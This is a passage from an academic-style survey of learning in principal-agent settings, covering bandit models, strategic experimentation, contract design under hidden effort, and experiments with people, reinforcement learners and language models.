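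How much the agent can gain depends on the principal's alternatives. In the three-arm example, arm 1 is worth 0.6 to the agent. If the agent acts as if arm 1 were worth 0.89, the principal has to pay 0.39 for arm 2 and keeps 0.11. The principal still pays, because it would get only 0.1 from arm 1 without paying. The agent then earns 0.89 a round instead of 0.6 and takes almost the entire gain from cooperation. If the agent acts as if arm 1 were worth 0.91, the principal stops paying and the agent earns 0.6 again.

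The agent can bluff this precisely only if it knows what each arm is worth to the principal. Dogan and colleagues argue that agents in most of their applications don't know this and don't try to find out, and they leave the analysis of agents that do to future research.

Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, study such a sophisticated agent. It knows both sides' rewards and the principal's algorithm. Each round it also gets a new, random private type, which affects what both sides earn. The principal announces how it will respond to each possible report, the agent reports a type, truthfully or not, and both then act. The principal sees only the reports and its own results.

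The agent might lie in one round to mislead the principal and profit later. The principal can defend against this by waiting before it uses the agent's reports, because the agent is assumed to be less patient than the principal. Suppose the agent values each round 10% less than the one before, and the principal waits 100 rounds before it lets a report influence its policy. Even a gain of 1 in every round from then on is worth less than 0.0003 to the agent today. The agent therefore behaves almost as if only the current round mattered.

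Once the agent's long-term motives no longer affect its reports, the principal can learn the agent's preferences from those reports in few rounds, using a method similar to binary search. The principal's total regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The principal must still leave the agent an ordinary information rent. Wu and colleagues' benchmark is the best policy against an agent that picks whichever report gives it the highest payoff in the current round, so the principal has to make truthful reports worthwhile. Delay only stops the agent from adding to this rent by manipulating what the principal learns. It would not work against an agent as patient as the principal.

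### When learning gives away the agent's private information

If the agent's private information stays the same throughout the game, learning itself can destroy the agent's information rent. *Robust Learning with Private Information* (Okumura, 2026) studies firms that let an algorithm deal with a platform, such as advertisers that use automated bidding. The algorithm is public, but the platform doesn't know how much an advertisement is worth to the firm.

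Suppose the firm's value is 0.4 with probability 40% and 0.2 otherwise. In each round the firm bids high or low and then finds out what it pays. A high bid wins at the platform's current price, and a low bid wins nothing. If the platform had to choose one price for the whole game, it would pick 0.2, which every firm is willing to pay, because a price of 0.4 would earn only 0.16 on average. A high-value firm therefore keeps an information rent of 0.2 a round.

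A platform that adapts its price can take this rent away. It first charges 0.3, which is a good deal for a high-value firm and a bad one for a low-value firm. Suppose the algorithm's regret over a million rounds is at most 2,000. Each wrong bid at this price costs the firm 0.1, so it can make at most about 20,000 wrong bids. After 50,000 rounds, a high-value firm has bid high at least 30,000 times and a low-value firm at most 20,000 times, so the platform knows which one it faces. It then charges a high-value firm slightly less than 0.4 or a low-value firm slightly less than 0.2. As the game gets longer, the test takes up a smaller share of it, and the firm's average profit approaches zero whatever its value.

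Okumura proves that this works against every no-regret algorithm, including those with low swap regret. The result is consistent with Lin and Chen's upper bound, which assumes that the agent has no private information. Low swap regret prevents the platform from earning more than it could if it knew the firm's value from the start, but a platform that knew the value would take everything.

The firm's regret doesn't show the problem, because ordinary regret is calculated with the platform's prices held fixed. A high-value firm that pays 0.39 for the rest of the game earns 0.01 a round, the most it could have earned at those prices. But if it had bid low during the test, the platform would later have charged it 0.19, and it would have earned 0.21 a round. A firm that cares about the long run therefore has a reason to bluff, but a no-regret algorithm prevents it from doing so.

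Okumura's alternative is an algorithm that tests the platform and leaves if the terms change. It has three phases:

1. The firm tries every action equally often, whatever its own value is, and records how often it wins and what it pays.
2. It looks for the most profitable action and plays it, while checking that wins and payments still match the records from the first phase.
3. If they clearly differ, it stops trading for good.

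The platform learns nothing about the firm's value in the first phase, so it has to set its terms without knowing it. If it changes them later, it loses the firm's business. The firm therefore makes at least as much profit as it would have if the platform had committed to its best fixed terms. For the high-value firm, that is 0.2 a round. (The proof requires at least one more action than there are possible values, so this firm would need a third possible bid.) If the platform's terms don't depend on the firm's behaviour, a refined version of the algorithm has regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate.

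The exit rule would also make the algorithm stop trading after a harmless change in the market, such as a shift in demand, because the algorithm can't distinguish such a change from exploitation. It reacts to differences in both directions, so even a lasting price cut could make it leave.

### Choosing a learning rule

If the principal adapts to the agent's learning rule, the agent's choice of rule is a strategic first move. Okumura treats a learning algorithm as a way for the agent to commit itself. The table compares the agent's earnings per round in three of the examples above when the principal makes the best use of each rule. In the first example, full effort costs slightly less than 1/2, so the best constant share is 2/3.

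| Example | Mean-based rule | Rule with low swap regret | Rule that tests and leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of effort | 0 | 0.17 | not studied |
| Four levels of effort | 0.65 | 0 | not studied |
| High-value firm on a platform | 0 | 0 | at least 0.2 |

No learning rule is best for the agent in all three examples. Low swap regret protects the agent in the first, but reduces its payoff by 0.65 a round in the second. A principal that can't exploit the agent later has no reason to pay it generously at the start. Guruganesh and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore be better off with a learning rule that has weaker guarantees.

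This advantage depends on the agent sticking to its rule. In the example with four levels of effort, an agent that stopped working as soon as the payments ended would average 0.92 a round instead of 0.65. But the principal would then average only 0.67, less than the 0.90 it gets from a constant share of 0.10. A principal that expected this would offer the constant share from the start, and the agent would earn nothing.

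## What happens when both sides reason ahead about what the other believes?

In economists' models of experimentation, both sides plan ahead, whereas in the last section one side usually followed a fixed learning rule. Both start with the same prior, a probability for each possible state of the world, and update it by Bayes' rule as results come in. In equilibrium, each side's plan is the best it can do given the other's. Economists call an equilibrium inefficient if the players earn less in it than the most they could earn together, and they use this comparison instead of regret.

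Most of these models have a single uncertain project. A good project may succeed in any round when somebody works on it, while a bad one never succeeds. A player's belief is the probability they assign to the project being good. It falls after each failed attempt and jumps to 1 at the first success.

### Free-riding among equals

Even without a principal, learners who see each other's results experiment too little. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) studies players who each divide their effort between a safe option and a risky one. For example, health authorities may choose between an established drug and a new one that is either highly effective or useless. Each authority learns from the others' trials, so it would rather let them run the trials.

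The safe option pays s per unit of time. The risky option pays g on average if it is good and nothing if it is bad, and it is good for all players or for none. If N players cooperate, they should all keep trying the risky option until their shared belief falls to

cut-off belief = ρs / [(ρ + N)(g − s) + ρs],

where ρ is the discount rate divided by the rate at which a good option produces successes. Setting N = 1 gives the cut-off for a player on its own. The cut-off is lower for larger groups because each result informs more people.

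The table uses s = 1, g = 2, ρ = 1 and a prior of 0.6. The last column gives the chance that the players abandon a risky option that is in fact good.

| Players | Cut-off belief | Chance of abandoning a good option |
|---|---|---|
| One, ignoring the value of learning | 0.50 | 67% |
| One, planning ahead | 0.33 | 33% |
| Two, cooperating | 0.25 | 22% |
| Five, cooperating | 0.14 | 11% |
| Five, each looking after itself | 0.33 | 33% |

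The first row corresponds to the greedy learning agent of the bandit models. The last row describes the only symmetric equilibrium in which choices depend solely on the current belief. In this equilibrium, five players learn no more in total than one would alone. When the belief is close to 0.14, a player who runs a trial gives up about five times what they gain from the result, so nobody runs one.

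The extra players also slow learning. At a belief of 0.4, a single player would put all its effort into the risky option. According to Keller and colleagues' formula, each of five players puts in only about 3%, so the group experiments about a sixth as much as one player would.

Players can do better by taking turns. If they swap roles only a limited number of times, whoever runs the last trial stops at the single-player cut-off. If they keep swapping after smaller and smaller changes in belief, there is no last trial, and the group can get close to the efficient amount of experimentation, though it takes longer than a cooperating group would.

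In an earlier model by Bolton and Harris (1999), the presence of others also encourages experimentation. Payoffs are noisy, so good and bad news arrives all the time. A player may keep experimenting past the point where it would stop alone, because a promising result would get the others to experiment and it would learn from them. This encouragement effect can't occur in Keller and colleagues' model, where the first success leaves nothing more to learn. Keller and Rady, in *Strategic Experimentation with Poisson Bandits*, find the effect in every equilibrium of a model in which successes arrive at either a high or a low rate.

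The amount of unavoidable inefficiency depends on which strategies the players can use. *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner and colleagues, 2019) proves that efficient equilibria exist whenever payoffs include continuous random noise, as in Bolton and Harris's model. It traces the inefficiency in earlier work to the restriction that strategies depend only on current beliefs. Without that restriction, players can also respond to others' past actions, for example by experimenting less after someone has shirked.

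Das, Klein and Schmid (2024) let the safe option pay one player more than the other. If the difference is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which each player experiments until its belief falls to its own cut-off, and the player with the better safe option experiments less. They suggest this is one reason innovations often come from start-ups rather than market leaders.

In most of these models, the players can see each other's actions. *Learning to Disagree in a Game of Experimentation*, by Bonatti and Hörner, studies a game in which news comes as public breakdowns. If actions are hidden, the players choose at random when to stop, so they end up with different beliefs and a lower joint payoff than if they could see each other's actions.

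### How hidden shirking separates beliefs

A principal that hires an agent to experiment learns little from a failure unless the agent really tried. Suppose the prior probability that the project is good is 0.5, and effort costs the agent c per round. If the agent works on a good project, the project succeeds with probability 0.4. If the agent shirks, the project can't succeed. The principal sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays a bonus if it does.

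After a failed round in which the principal believes the agent worked, its belief falls to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375.

An agent that secretly shirked has learned nothing, so its belief is still 0.5. The principal's belief is 0.375, so it expects effort to succeed with probability 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.15. At that probability, the smallest bonus that covers the cost of effort, c, is c/0.15 = 6.67c. The agent that shirked expects effort to succeed with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the same bonus is worth 1.33c to it, which leaves a rent of 0.33c after the cost of effort.

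This rent makes effort more expensive in the first round. If there were no second round, a bonus of 5c would be enough. With a second round to come, an agent that works now has to earn at least the 0.33c it could get by shirking now and working later. The first bonus therefore has to satisfy

0.2 × bonus − c ≥ 0.33c,

which gives 6.67c again. The two bonuses are equal because an agent that doesn't discount the future would otherwise wait for the larger one. For the same reason, every bonus in a longer project must be at least as high as the last one, which the principal sets when its belief is lowest. The first-round bonus rises from 5c for one round to 6.67c for two, 9.44c for three and 14.1c for four.

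In equilibrium, the principal pays the higher bonus to keep the agent working every time, so the two sides' beliefs never diverge.

### Funding an entrepreneur

Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard and Learning*, apply this mechanism to an entrepreneur who has no money and relies on an investor. The entrepreneur can put each round's funds into the project or secretly keep them. The funds take the place of the cost of effort, but a success ends the funding, so the entrepreneur also loses the chance to keep later funds.

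In the two-round example, with funds of c per round, the entrepreneur must receive 7.67c for a success in the first round. Of this, 5c makes up for not keeping the current funds, and another c makes up for losing the second round's funds after a success. Bergemann and Hege call the remaining 1.67c the learning rent. It offsets the advantage of knowing that the project hasn't had a real trial. That advantage is worth 0.33c, which is divided by 0.2 because the entrepreneur has only a 0.2 chance of collecting the reward.

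Now suppose a success is worth 18c. A fourth round is still worth funding, because its expected prize of 1.28c exceeds its cost. The table shows the best the two can do with a long-term contract if neither discounts the future.

| Round | Belief | Expected prize | Smallest reward for success | Investor's expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 3.60c | 11.4c | +0.31c |
| 2 | 0.375 | 2.70c | 10.4c | +0.13c |
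| 3 | 0.26 | 1.91c | 9.4c | −0.09c |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.28c | no full funding | – |

Funding all four rounds would require rewards worth 7.0c on average, but the whole project is worth only 4.7c after its costs. With three rounds, the rewards come to 4.2c and the project is worth 4.6c. Because investors compete, the entrepreneur gets the 0.4c difference and could use it to pay for a small part of a fourth round.

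A series of one-round contracts would end the project even sooner. In each round, the investor must recover c and the entrepreneur must earn at least c, so funding stops after the second round, when the expected prize falls below 2c. In general, one-round funding stops at twice the efficient stopping belief. A long-term contract helps because the investor can make a profit early and accept a loss later. Bergemann and Hege also show that when discounting is weak, the entrepreneur's share of the prize shrinks from round to round. This fits evidence they cite that founders' stakes shrink as venture capitalists put in more money.

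### When the investor can see what happens to the money

In *The Financing of Innovation* (2001), Bergemann and Hege find that an investor who can watch the entrepreneur does worse than one who can't, if neither side can commit itself beyond the current round. The first investor sees any misuse of funds but can't prove it in court, and the second sees nothing.

If the investor sees that the entrepreneur kept the money, neither changes their belief about the project, so the investor is willing to fund it again on the same terms. The entrepreneur could keep the money in every round, forever. To make that less attractive, the investor has to release money slowly.

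An investor who can't see whether the entrepreneur misuses the money takes each failure as bad news and eventually stops funding, whatever the entrepreneur did. The entrepreneur can still earn a learning rent, but can't keep getting funded indefinitely, because the investor's ignorance works as a commitment to stop.

Suppose the prize is six times the average cost of completing a good project, and the discount rate is a tenth of the rate at which a fully funded good project succeeds. Efficient funding would continue at the full rate until the belief falls to 0.17. Both kinds of investor stop at 0.33, but they get there differently:

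| Belief | Investor sees misuse | Investor doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | about 40% of the full rate | about 40% of the full rate |
| 0.9 | below 40% | 43% |
| 0.57 | lower still | 100% |
| Just above 0.33 | close to zero | 100% |

Bergemann and Hege prove that if the investor can't see the misuse, funding is faster at every belief and the project is worth more. This result depends on the open-ended horizon. With a short enough fixed deadline, the entrepreneur can't restart the project many times anyway, and seeing the misuse becomes an advantage because it removes the learning rent.

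Hörner and Samuelson (2013), in *Incentives for experimenting agents*, also study hidden actions and a principal that can't commit. In their efficient equilibria, the agent experiments as much as possible at the start, and then both sides switch to the worst equilibrium available. In the two-round example, the prospect of the second round raises the first bonus from 5c to 6.67c. If both sides expect little from the second round, the agent gains less by shirking in the first, so the principal can pay a smaller bonus. But the relationship then weakens or ends while the project is still worth pursuing, as Samuelson pointed out when presenting an earlier version of the paper.

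### Agents who can pay in advance

The agent earns a rent only because it has no money. If it had money, the principal in the two-round effort example could charge it 0.33c at the start and recover the whole rent. More generally, the principal could sell the agent the project at its expected value. The agent would then receive the full prize for a success and would experiment for as long as is efficient.

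*Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) shows when this solution fails. In its main model, the principal can commit to a long-term contract and the agent can pay in advance, but the agent's effort is hidden and only the agent knows its own ability. A more able agent is more likely to succeed in each round on a good project. If either effort or ability were observable, the principal could achieve the efficient result and keep all the surplus. When both are hidden, the high-ability agent still experiments for the efficient length of time, but the principal usually stops the low-ability agent too early.

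Suppose a success is worth 8c, and low- and high-ability agents succeed on a good project with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Two rounds are efficient for both. The low-ability agent's contract then has a bonus of 6.67c in each round and an entry fee of 0.33c. A high-ability agent would earn 0.77c from this contract, so the principal must let it earn at least that much from its own contract. Shortening the low-ability contract to one round, with a bonus of 5c and no fee, would reduce what the high-ability agent could earn from it to 0.5c.

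Cutting the second round therefore saves the principal 0.27c on each high-ability agent but loses 0.16c on each low-ability one. The principal gains overall if more than about 38% of agents have high ability, even though a low-ability agent's project would have been worth another try.

The efficient time to stop doesn't always rise with ability. If a success is worth 18c, an agent whose chance of success on a good project is 0.4 should try up to four times, but one whose chance is 0.8 should try only up to twice, because the more able agent's failures are stronger evidence that the project is bad.

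Halac and colleagues show that when agents discount the future and the high-ability agent should experiment longer, the low-ability agent's bonuses have to rise over time. Rewards fall in Bergemann and Hege's model, but the results are consistent because Halac and colleagues' agent bears its own effort cost and doesn't lose a flow of funds by succeeding, while discounting gives it a reason to hurry. They compare the contract to arrangements where a company sells seeds to a farmer and promises to buy the crop at set prices. An equivalent contract pays the agent in advance and charges growing penalties for each round without a success, much as an author may have to return an advance if the book never appears.

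The form of the contract also matters if the agent can fake a success. In *The Importance of Being Honest*, the principal cares only about the first success but may reward later ones instead. An agent whose first success was genuine has learned that the project is good and expects more successes, so the later rewards are worth more to it than to an agent that faked the first one.

### Why long relationships make effort more expensive

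An entry fee also doesn't fully solve the problem for an agent that dislikes risk. *The Curse of Long Horizons* (Bhaskar and Mailath, 2018) studies a worker and an employer who are both unsure how hard a job is. The employer can commit only to the current round's pay. If the worker secretly shirks, output tends to be low and the employer concludes that the job is harder than it is. The employer then offers a generous next contract to compensate for the supposed difficulty.

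Suppose a worker who makes an effort produces a good result with probability 0.6 if the job is easy and 0.4 if it is hard. Shirking lowers each probability by 0.2. Both sides initially believe the job is easy with probability 0.5. In a single round, effort is worthwhile only if the reward for a good result gives the worker at least 5c more utility than the reward for a bad one.

If the worker shirks with one more round to come, it will end up with a belief that the job is easy that is, on average, 0.04 higher than the employer's. This difference is worth 0.04c to the worker under the next contract, so the reward gap in the first of two rounds has to be 5.2c.

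Bhaskar and Mailath prove that this seemingly negligible effect keeps growing with the length of the relationship if the employer wants effort in every round, even though both sides eventually learn the truth in a long relationship. A small rent in the last round requires a larger reward gap in the round before. That larger gap makes a difference in beliefs more valuable, which requires a still larger gap one round earlier, and so on. In this example, their bound implies that the gain from shirking is at least 0.04c times the number of remaining rounds. With 25 rounds to come and a belief of 0.5, the gain is at least c, and the reward gap has to be at least 10c instead of 5c.

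A larger gap exposes the worker to more risk, so the employer has to pay a higher average wage. In a long enough relationship, demanding effort in every round can't be optimal. The proof requires a condition on how effort and job difficulty affect results. This condition always holds when only two results are possible.

The conclusion reverses if a reputation for being good at the job greatly improves the worker's other opportunities. Shirking then damages those opportunities, so the worker has a reason to work harder early on. Bhaskar and Mailath's result applies when the two sides learn mainly about this particular job.

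### Learning slowly without commitment

A principal that can't commit also has trouble learning what the agent already knows, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. Suppose a job is worth 10 to the principal and costs the worker either 4 or 8, and only the worker knows which. If the principal pays 8, a low-cost worker earns 4 a round. Once the principal finds out that the cost is 4, it will pay only 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the low-cost worker would lose future earnings worth 36, so it would reveal its cost only for a one-off wage of 40. A high-cost worker would accept that wage too and then quit, so the principal would learn nothing.

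*Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) shows that the principal may escape this trap if productivity changes over time. The principal can then learn the agent's private information gradually, and in some cases eventually earns as much as if it had known that information from the start.

In the same example, a temporary drop in productivity can help the principal learn the worker's cost. Suppose a slump reduces the value of the job to 6 for 30 rounds. The principal won't hire a high-cost worker then, so a low-cost worker that hides its cost earns nothing until the slump ends. Because of this delay, its later earnings are worth only 1.7 to it now, so it will reveal its cost for a wage of 5.7, which a high-cost worker would refuse. The principal makes a small profit even in that round and pays 4 afterwards.

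What the principal learns thus depends on events during the relationship. Acharya and Ortner find that early shocks can determine the principal's long-run earnings, so two relationships that start out identical may end up very different.

### What the players have to know

The economists' models and the bandit models make different demands on the two sides.

| | Economists' models | Bandit models |
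|---|---|---|
| Knowledge at the start | The possible states and their probabilities | Little beyond the range of the rewards |
| The agent's choices | The best plan for the whole game | Usually a fixed learning rule |
| Why beliefs could differ | The agent secretly shirks | The agent sees rewards that the principal doesn't |
| Usual problem | One risky project | Many arms |
| Measure | Payoff in equilibrium | Regret |

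In the equilibrium of an economist's model, unlike in the bandit models, the principal can calculate exactly what the agent believes, and it pays the agent a rent so that the calculation stays correct. Bandit algorithms need thousands of rounds to find prices by trial and error, so their regret bounds are of little use for a project that should end after four rounds. The economists' contracts work from the first round, but only if the principal and the agent actually start with the same prior.

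Suppose a success is worth 8c and the principal offers the two-round contract with bonuses of 6.67c and no entry fee. The principal thinks both sides start with a belief of 0.5, but the agent's belief is 0.35. The agent's expected bonus from effort is then only 0.93c, which is less than the effort cost c, so it shirks in both rounds. The principal takes the two failures as evidence, lowers its belief to 0.26 and abandons the project, even though the agent never tried it. Even at the agent's belief of 0.35, one attempt would have been worth its cost.

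## What have experiments with people and learning machines shown?

Apart from simulations such as those of the energy market and the two firms, most experiments either leave out payments or let only one side learn at a time.

### Helping a person who is still finding out what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps a person choose among arms. In each round, the person asks for an arm, and the robot plays that arm or another one. The person then sees which arm was played and receives the reward. The robot tries to maximize the rewards but never sees them. The two sides have the same interests, so no payments are necessary.

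If the person already knows what they like and only occasionally asks for the wrong arm, the robot can play the arm they have requested most often. Its total regret then stays bounded however long the game lasts. But if the person is a greedy learner stuck on a worse arm, the robot takes the repeated requests as evidence that this arm is better. To prevent this, the robot can play every arm from time to time, whatever the person asks for. Because the robot chooses which arm to play, it doesn't have to pay for these samples as Liu and Ratliff's principal does.

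Chan and colleagues also found that people who learn better alone don't always do better with help. They simulated people with several learning rules in games with four arms and 50 rounds. One rule, win-stay-lose-shift, repeats an arm after a success and switches to a random other arm after a failure. It performs badly alone. With two arms that succeed 50% and 70% of the time, it plays the better one in only 62.5% of rounds, however long the game lasts.

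But this rule is ideal for the robot, because the person asks for the same arm again if it succeeded and for another if it failed. The robot can infer every reward from these requests and run the best available bandit algorithm, whatever the person asks for next. In the simulations, the robot's help reduced this person's regret from about 7.3 to 3.5. For a person using the Gittins index, a near-optimal rule, help raised regret from 3.2 to about 3.9.

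Part of this reversal comes from imperfect training, since a robot that always obeyed the second person would have kept their regret at 3.2. But the reversal also has a sound basis, because requests made under some rules reveal less about the rewards. Thompson sampling, for example, eventually finds the best arm without help, but it chooses partly at random, so its requests reveal less, and help reduced its regret by only 0.6. Across 12 rules, regret with help tended to be lower when the first five requests revealed more about the best arm (a correlation of −0.82). Win-stay-lose-shift has an advantage only if the robot can override requests. When the two sides take turns playing arms, communicating this way means that the person makes poor choices on their own turns.

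In each of these games, the person learns from rewards and the robot learns from the person's requests. But the people are simulated, and the robot has already practised on about 500,000 games with simulated people who used the same learning rule. When the robot wrongly assumed that a simulated person following the win-stay-lose-shift rule already knew what they liked, its help raised that person's regret by about 2.

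### Contracts between reinforcement learners

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with payments. In its Coin Game, a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The two earn most in total if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take them. The principal recommends an action to each agent and pays them according to what both do. It aims to maximise their joint reward while paying as little as possible.

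During training, the principal had access to the agents' estimates of what each action was worth, so it could calculate the payments it needed instead of searching for them. The agents' joint reward matched that of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30% of that reward.

Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch to test the principal's learned policy. The joint reward and the share paid out stayed about the same, and the agents followed the recommendations in 80% to 90% of states. Spending the same amount on a fixed bonus in proportion to the joint reward worked much worse, because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others. On a smaller grid, the principal needed to add small extra payments to get good results, similar to the safety margins in the bandit models.

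The test is good evidence that well-chosen payments can guide agents that start with no knowledge. It doesn't show whether a principal could find those payments while the agents' estimates were hidden and changing.

### Paying for work by language models

Customers usually pay for a language model's work by the token, a short piece of text. Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024) point out that this gives the provider a reason to secretly use a cheaper model. They propose paying according to the measured quality of the result.

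*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) tests a simple contract of this kind. The value of the agent's answers is proportional to their accuracy, and the agent receives a share of that value. The agent chooses between a small and a large language model and decides how many tokens to use, while the principal sees only the accuracy. In one case, the small model can solve at most about 50% of a set of maths problems and the large one at most about 82%, but the large one costs four times as much per token. The next table follows from the paper's fitted formulas, and its last column is the accuracy multiplied by the principal's share.

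| Share offered to the agent | Model the agent should use | Accuracy | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | small | 43% | 37 |
| 0.36 | small | 47% | 30 |
| 0.37 | large | 71% | 44 |
| 0.45 | large | 73% | 40 |

The principal's best offer is again the share at which the agent switches. In theory that share is 0.367, but the trained agent switched only at 0.409. A principal that relied on the theory and offered 0.37 would have got the small model and kept about 30 instead of 44.

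Sreenivas and Larson report that both sides converge to strategies close to those the theory predicts, but they never learned at the same time. The agent trained first, for 2,000 episodes with shares drawn at random. It then stopped learning while the principal tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 episodes.

This design removes the two-sided problem because the agent's switching point can't move while the principal is looking for it. The random shares also give the agent experience with both high and low offers. If the principal had chosen the shares from the start, it might have settled on a low one before the agent had learned what the large model could do.

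The agent in the main experiment was a bandit algorithm that picked a language model, not a language model itself. In an additional test, a stronger language model made the choice directly. It mostly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens.

In other experiments, language models play both roles. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), Kirshner and colleagues had one model choose a contract and another choose how much costly effort to make. The models preferred enforceable incentives to arrangements based on trust, and more deliberation brought them closer to equilibrium. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2026), Lu, Dhanda and colleagues found that GPT-4o responded only weakly to incentives, while o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. Both models are now several generations old. These studies test how models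 respond to incentives, not how two learners' changing estimates affect each other.

### People and machines that adapt to each other

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023; journal version 2025) provides the clearest evidence on simultaneous adaptation. In each of its three experiments, 20 participants moved a cursor to keep a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on both the participant's cursor position and a hidden action by a machine, which had a different quantity to minimise.

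In the first experiment, the machine adjusted its action in small steps to lower its own cost. When it adjusted slowly, play settled near the Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its action alone. When it adjusted quickly, it responded to each cursor position almost at once, so people could find the position that was best for them given its response. This in effect made them the leader in a Stackelberg game, and their costs fell.

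The third experiment reversed the roles. The machine committed to one rule for each trial, which set how it responded to the cursor, and changed the rule between trials to lower its own cost. This made the machine the principal in the sense used here, though it offered no payments. People still responded almost optimally to each rule, but play moved towards the machine's optimum, which left the people worse off.

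Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) confirmed the effect of speed in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, with 30 people in each version of the game. They also gave one group a map of the costs at nearby cursor positions, which moved play back towards the Nash equilibrium, a worse outcome for the person. This is probably because the map showed each cost with the machine's current action held fixed, so it left out how the machine would react. Ordinary regret also leaves out the other side's reaction, as in Okumura's example of the high-value firm.

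Both sides adapt in these games. But people see their exact cost at every moment, so a lucky or unlucky run of rewards can't mislead them, and there are no payments that could keep them away from a better option.

A learning opponent can also make a person's own learning harder. In *Evaluating Models of Human Behavior* (2019), people took the role of computer attackers facing three kinds of defence. They found it harder to learn against a defender that was itself a bandit learner than against a fixed or randomised one, which is an example of a sequential externality in a game of pure conflict.

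### Mistakes that people don't discover

In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) show how a steering algorithm can keep people from correcting a false estimate. They won a competition in which 3,521 people each made 100 choices between two options. The competing algorithms decided when a choice would earn a cent. Each algorithm was meant to draw people towards one of the options, but had to assign 25 rewards to each option.

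The winning algorithm rewarded people in a regular pattern as long as they kept choosing the target, and stopped the pattern if they tried the other option. It placed many of the other option's rewards in rounds when people were likely to stay with the target. As a result, people chose the target 69.8% of the time. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly collected 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

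The less often people tried the other option, the more easily the algorithm could hide that option's rewards. Their estimate of it therefore stayed low, much like a greedy agent's estimate of an arm it has stopped playing. The algorithm followed fixed rules, so only the people were learning.

Such steering doesn't always require a mathematical model of the learner, and using a wrong model can work less well than using none. In simulations reported in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), a reward schedule based on the correct model drew 64% of choices to the target. A schedule based on rules of thumb drew 55%, and one based on the wrong model drew 53%.

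### Assistants that learn from their users

Recent studies of assistants concentrate on the machine's learning. In *Deep Personalization* (2026), ten people used a desktop assistant for a week. By the fifth day, the assistant had learned to help when a user was filling in an unfinished part of a document and to stay silent when they were only reading it. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) compared adaptive and static assistants in a study of 34 people, who valued assistants whose learning was stable and could be corrected.

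Two further experiments involve closer cooperation. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), a robot estimated people's cost functions while helping them with a wrist movement task. For a typical participant among the 20, the estimates settled within about 20 seconds. In *CooT* (2025), 36 people played a cooking game with four kinds of artificial partner, and half of them preferred the one that adapted to them during play.

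The experiments measured how well the machines adapted and how people performed or rated the machines. A user of a new assistant may also be learning what kind of help they want. If the assistant stops offering a kind of help after one bad experience, the user may never find out that they would have come to like it.

### What a clean test would measure

None of the studies of people or language models above combines payments, hidden rewards and learning on both sides. One practical obstacle is that people learn more slowly than machines. proto.life's *Artificial Intelligence Is Learning to Manipulate You* (2021) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a manipulative algorithm on a neural network that imitated people, because training it on real people would have taken much longer.

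A clean test would compare four versions of the same game. The figures in the table are invented, except the first, which is the oracle's result in the three-arm example.

| What the principal knows at the start | What the agent knows at the start | Principal's average result per round |
|---|---|---|
| All average rewards | Its own average rewards | 0.40 |
| Nothing | Its own average rewards | 0.36 |
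| All average rewards | Nothing | 0.34 |
| Nothing | Nothing | 0.25 |

With these figures, the principal's earnings fall by 0.04 because of its own learning and by 0.06 because of the agent's. If these losses simply added up, the principal would earn 0.30 when both sides learn. It earns only 0.25, because the two learning processes disturb each other and reduce its earnings by another 0.05.

The experimenter could measure the effect on the agent by recording the offers from these games and replaying them to new agents, whose choices would not affect the offers. Any difference in what the two groups learned would then come from the principal's reactions. A third group that received no offers would show whether the payments helped or harmed the agents overall.

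The test also has to track the agent's beliefs, since a false estimate can last without affecting the measured regret. The experimenter can read an algorithm's estimates directly, and could ask human agents from time to time what they think each arm is worth and pay them for accurate answers.

The principal would need a simpler algorithm than those in the proofs. For a game with three arms and 100 rounds, Liu and Ratliff's formula requires about 1,500 plays of each arm in the first phase alone. Language models could play much longer games than people, but they would have to discover the rewards by playing. If the instructions stated the payoffs, the agent would have nothing to learn about its own rewards.
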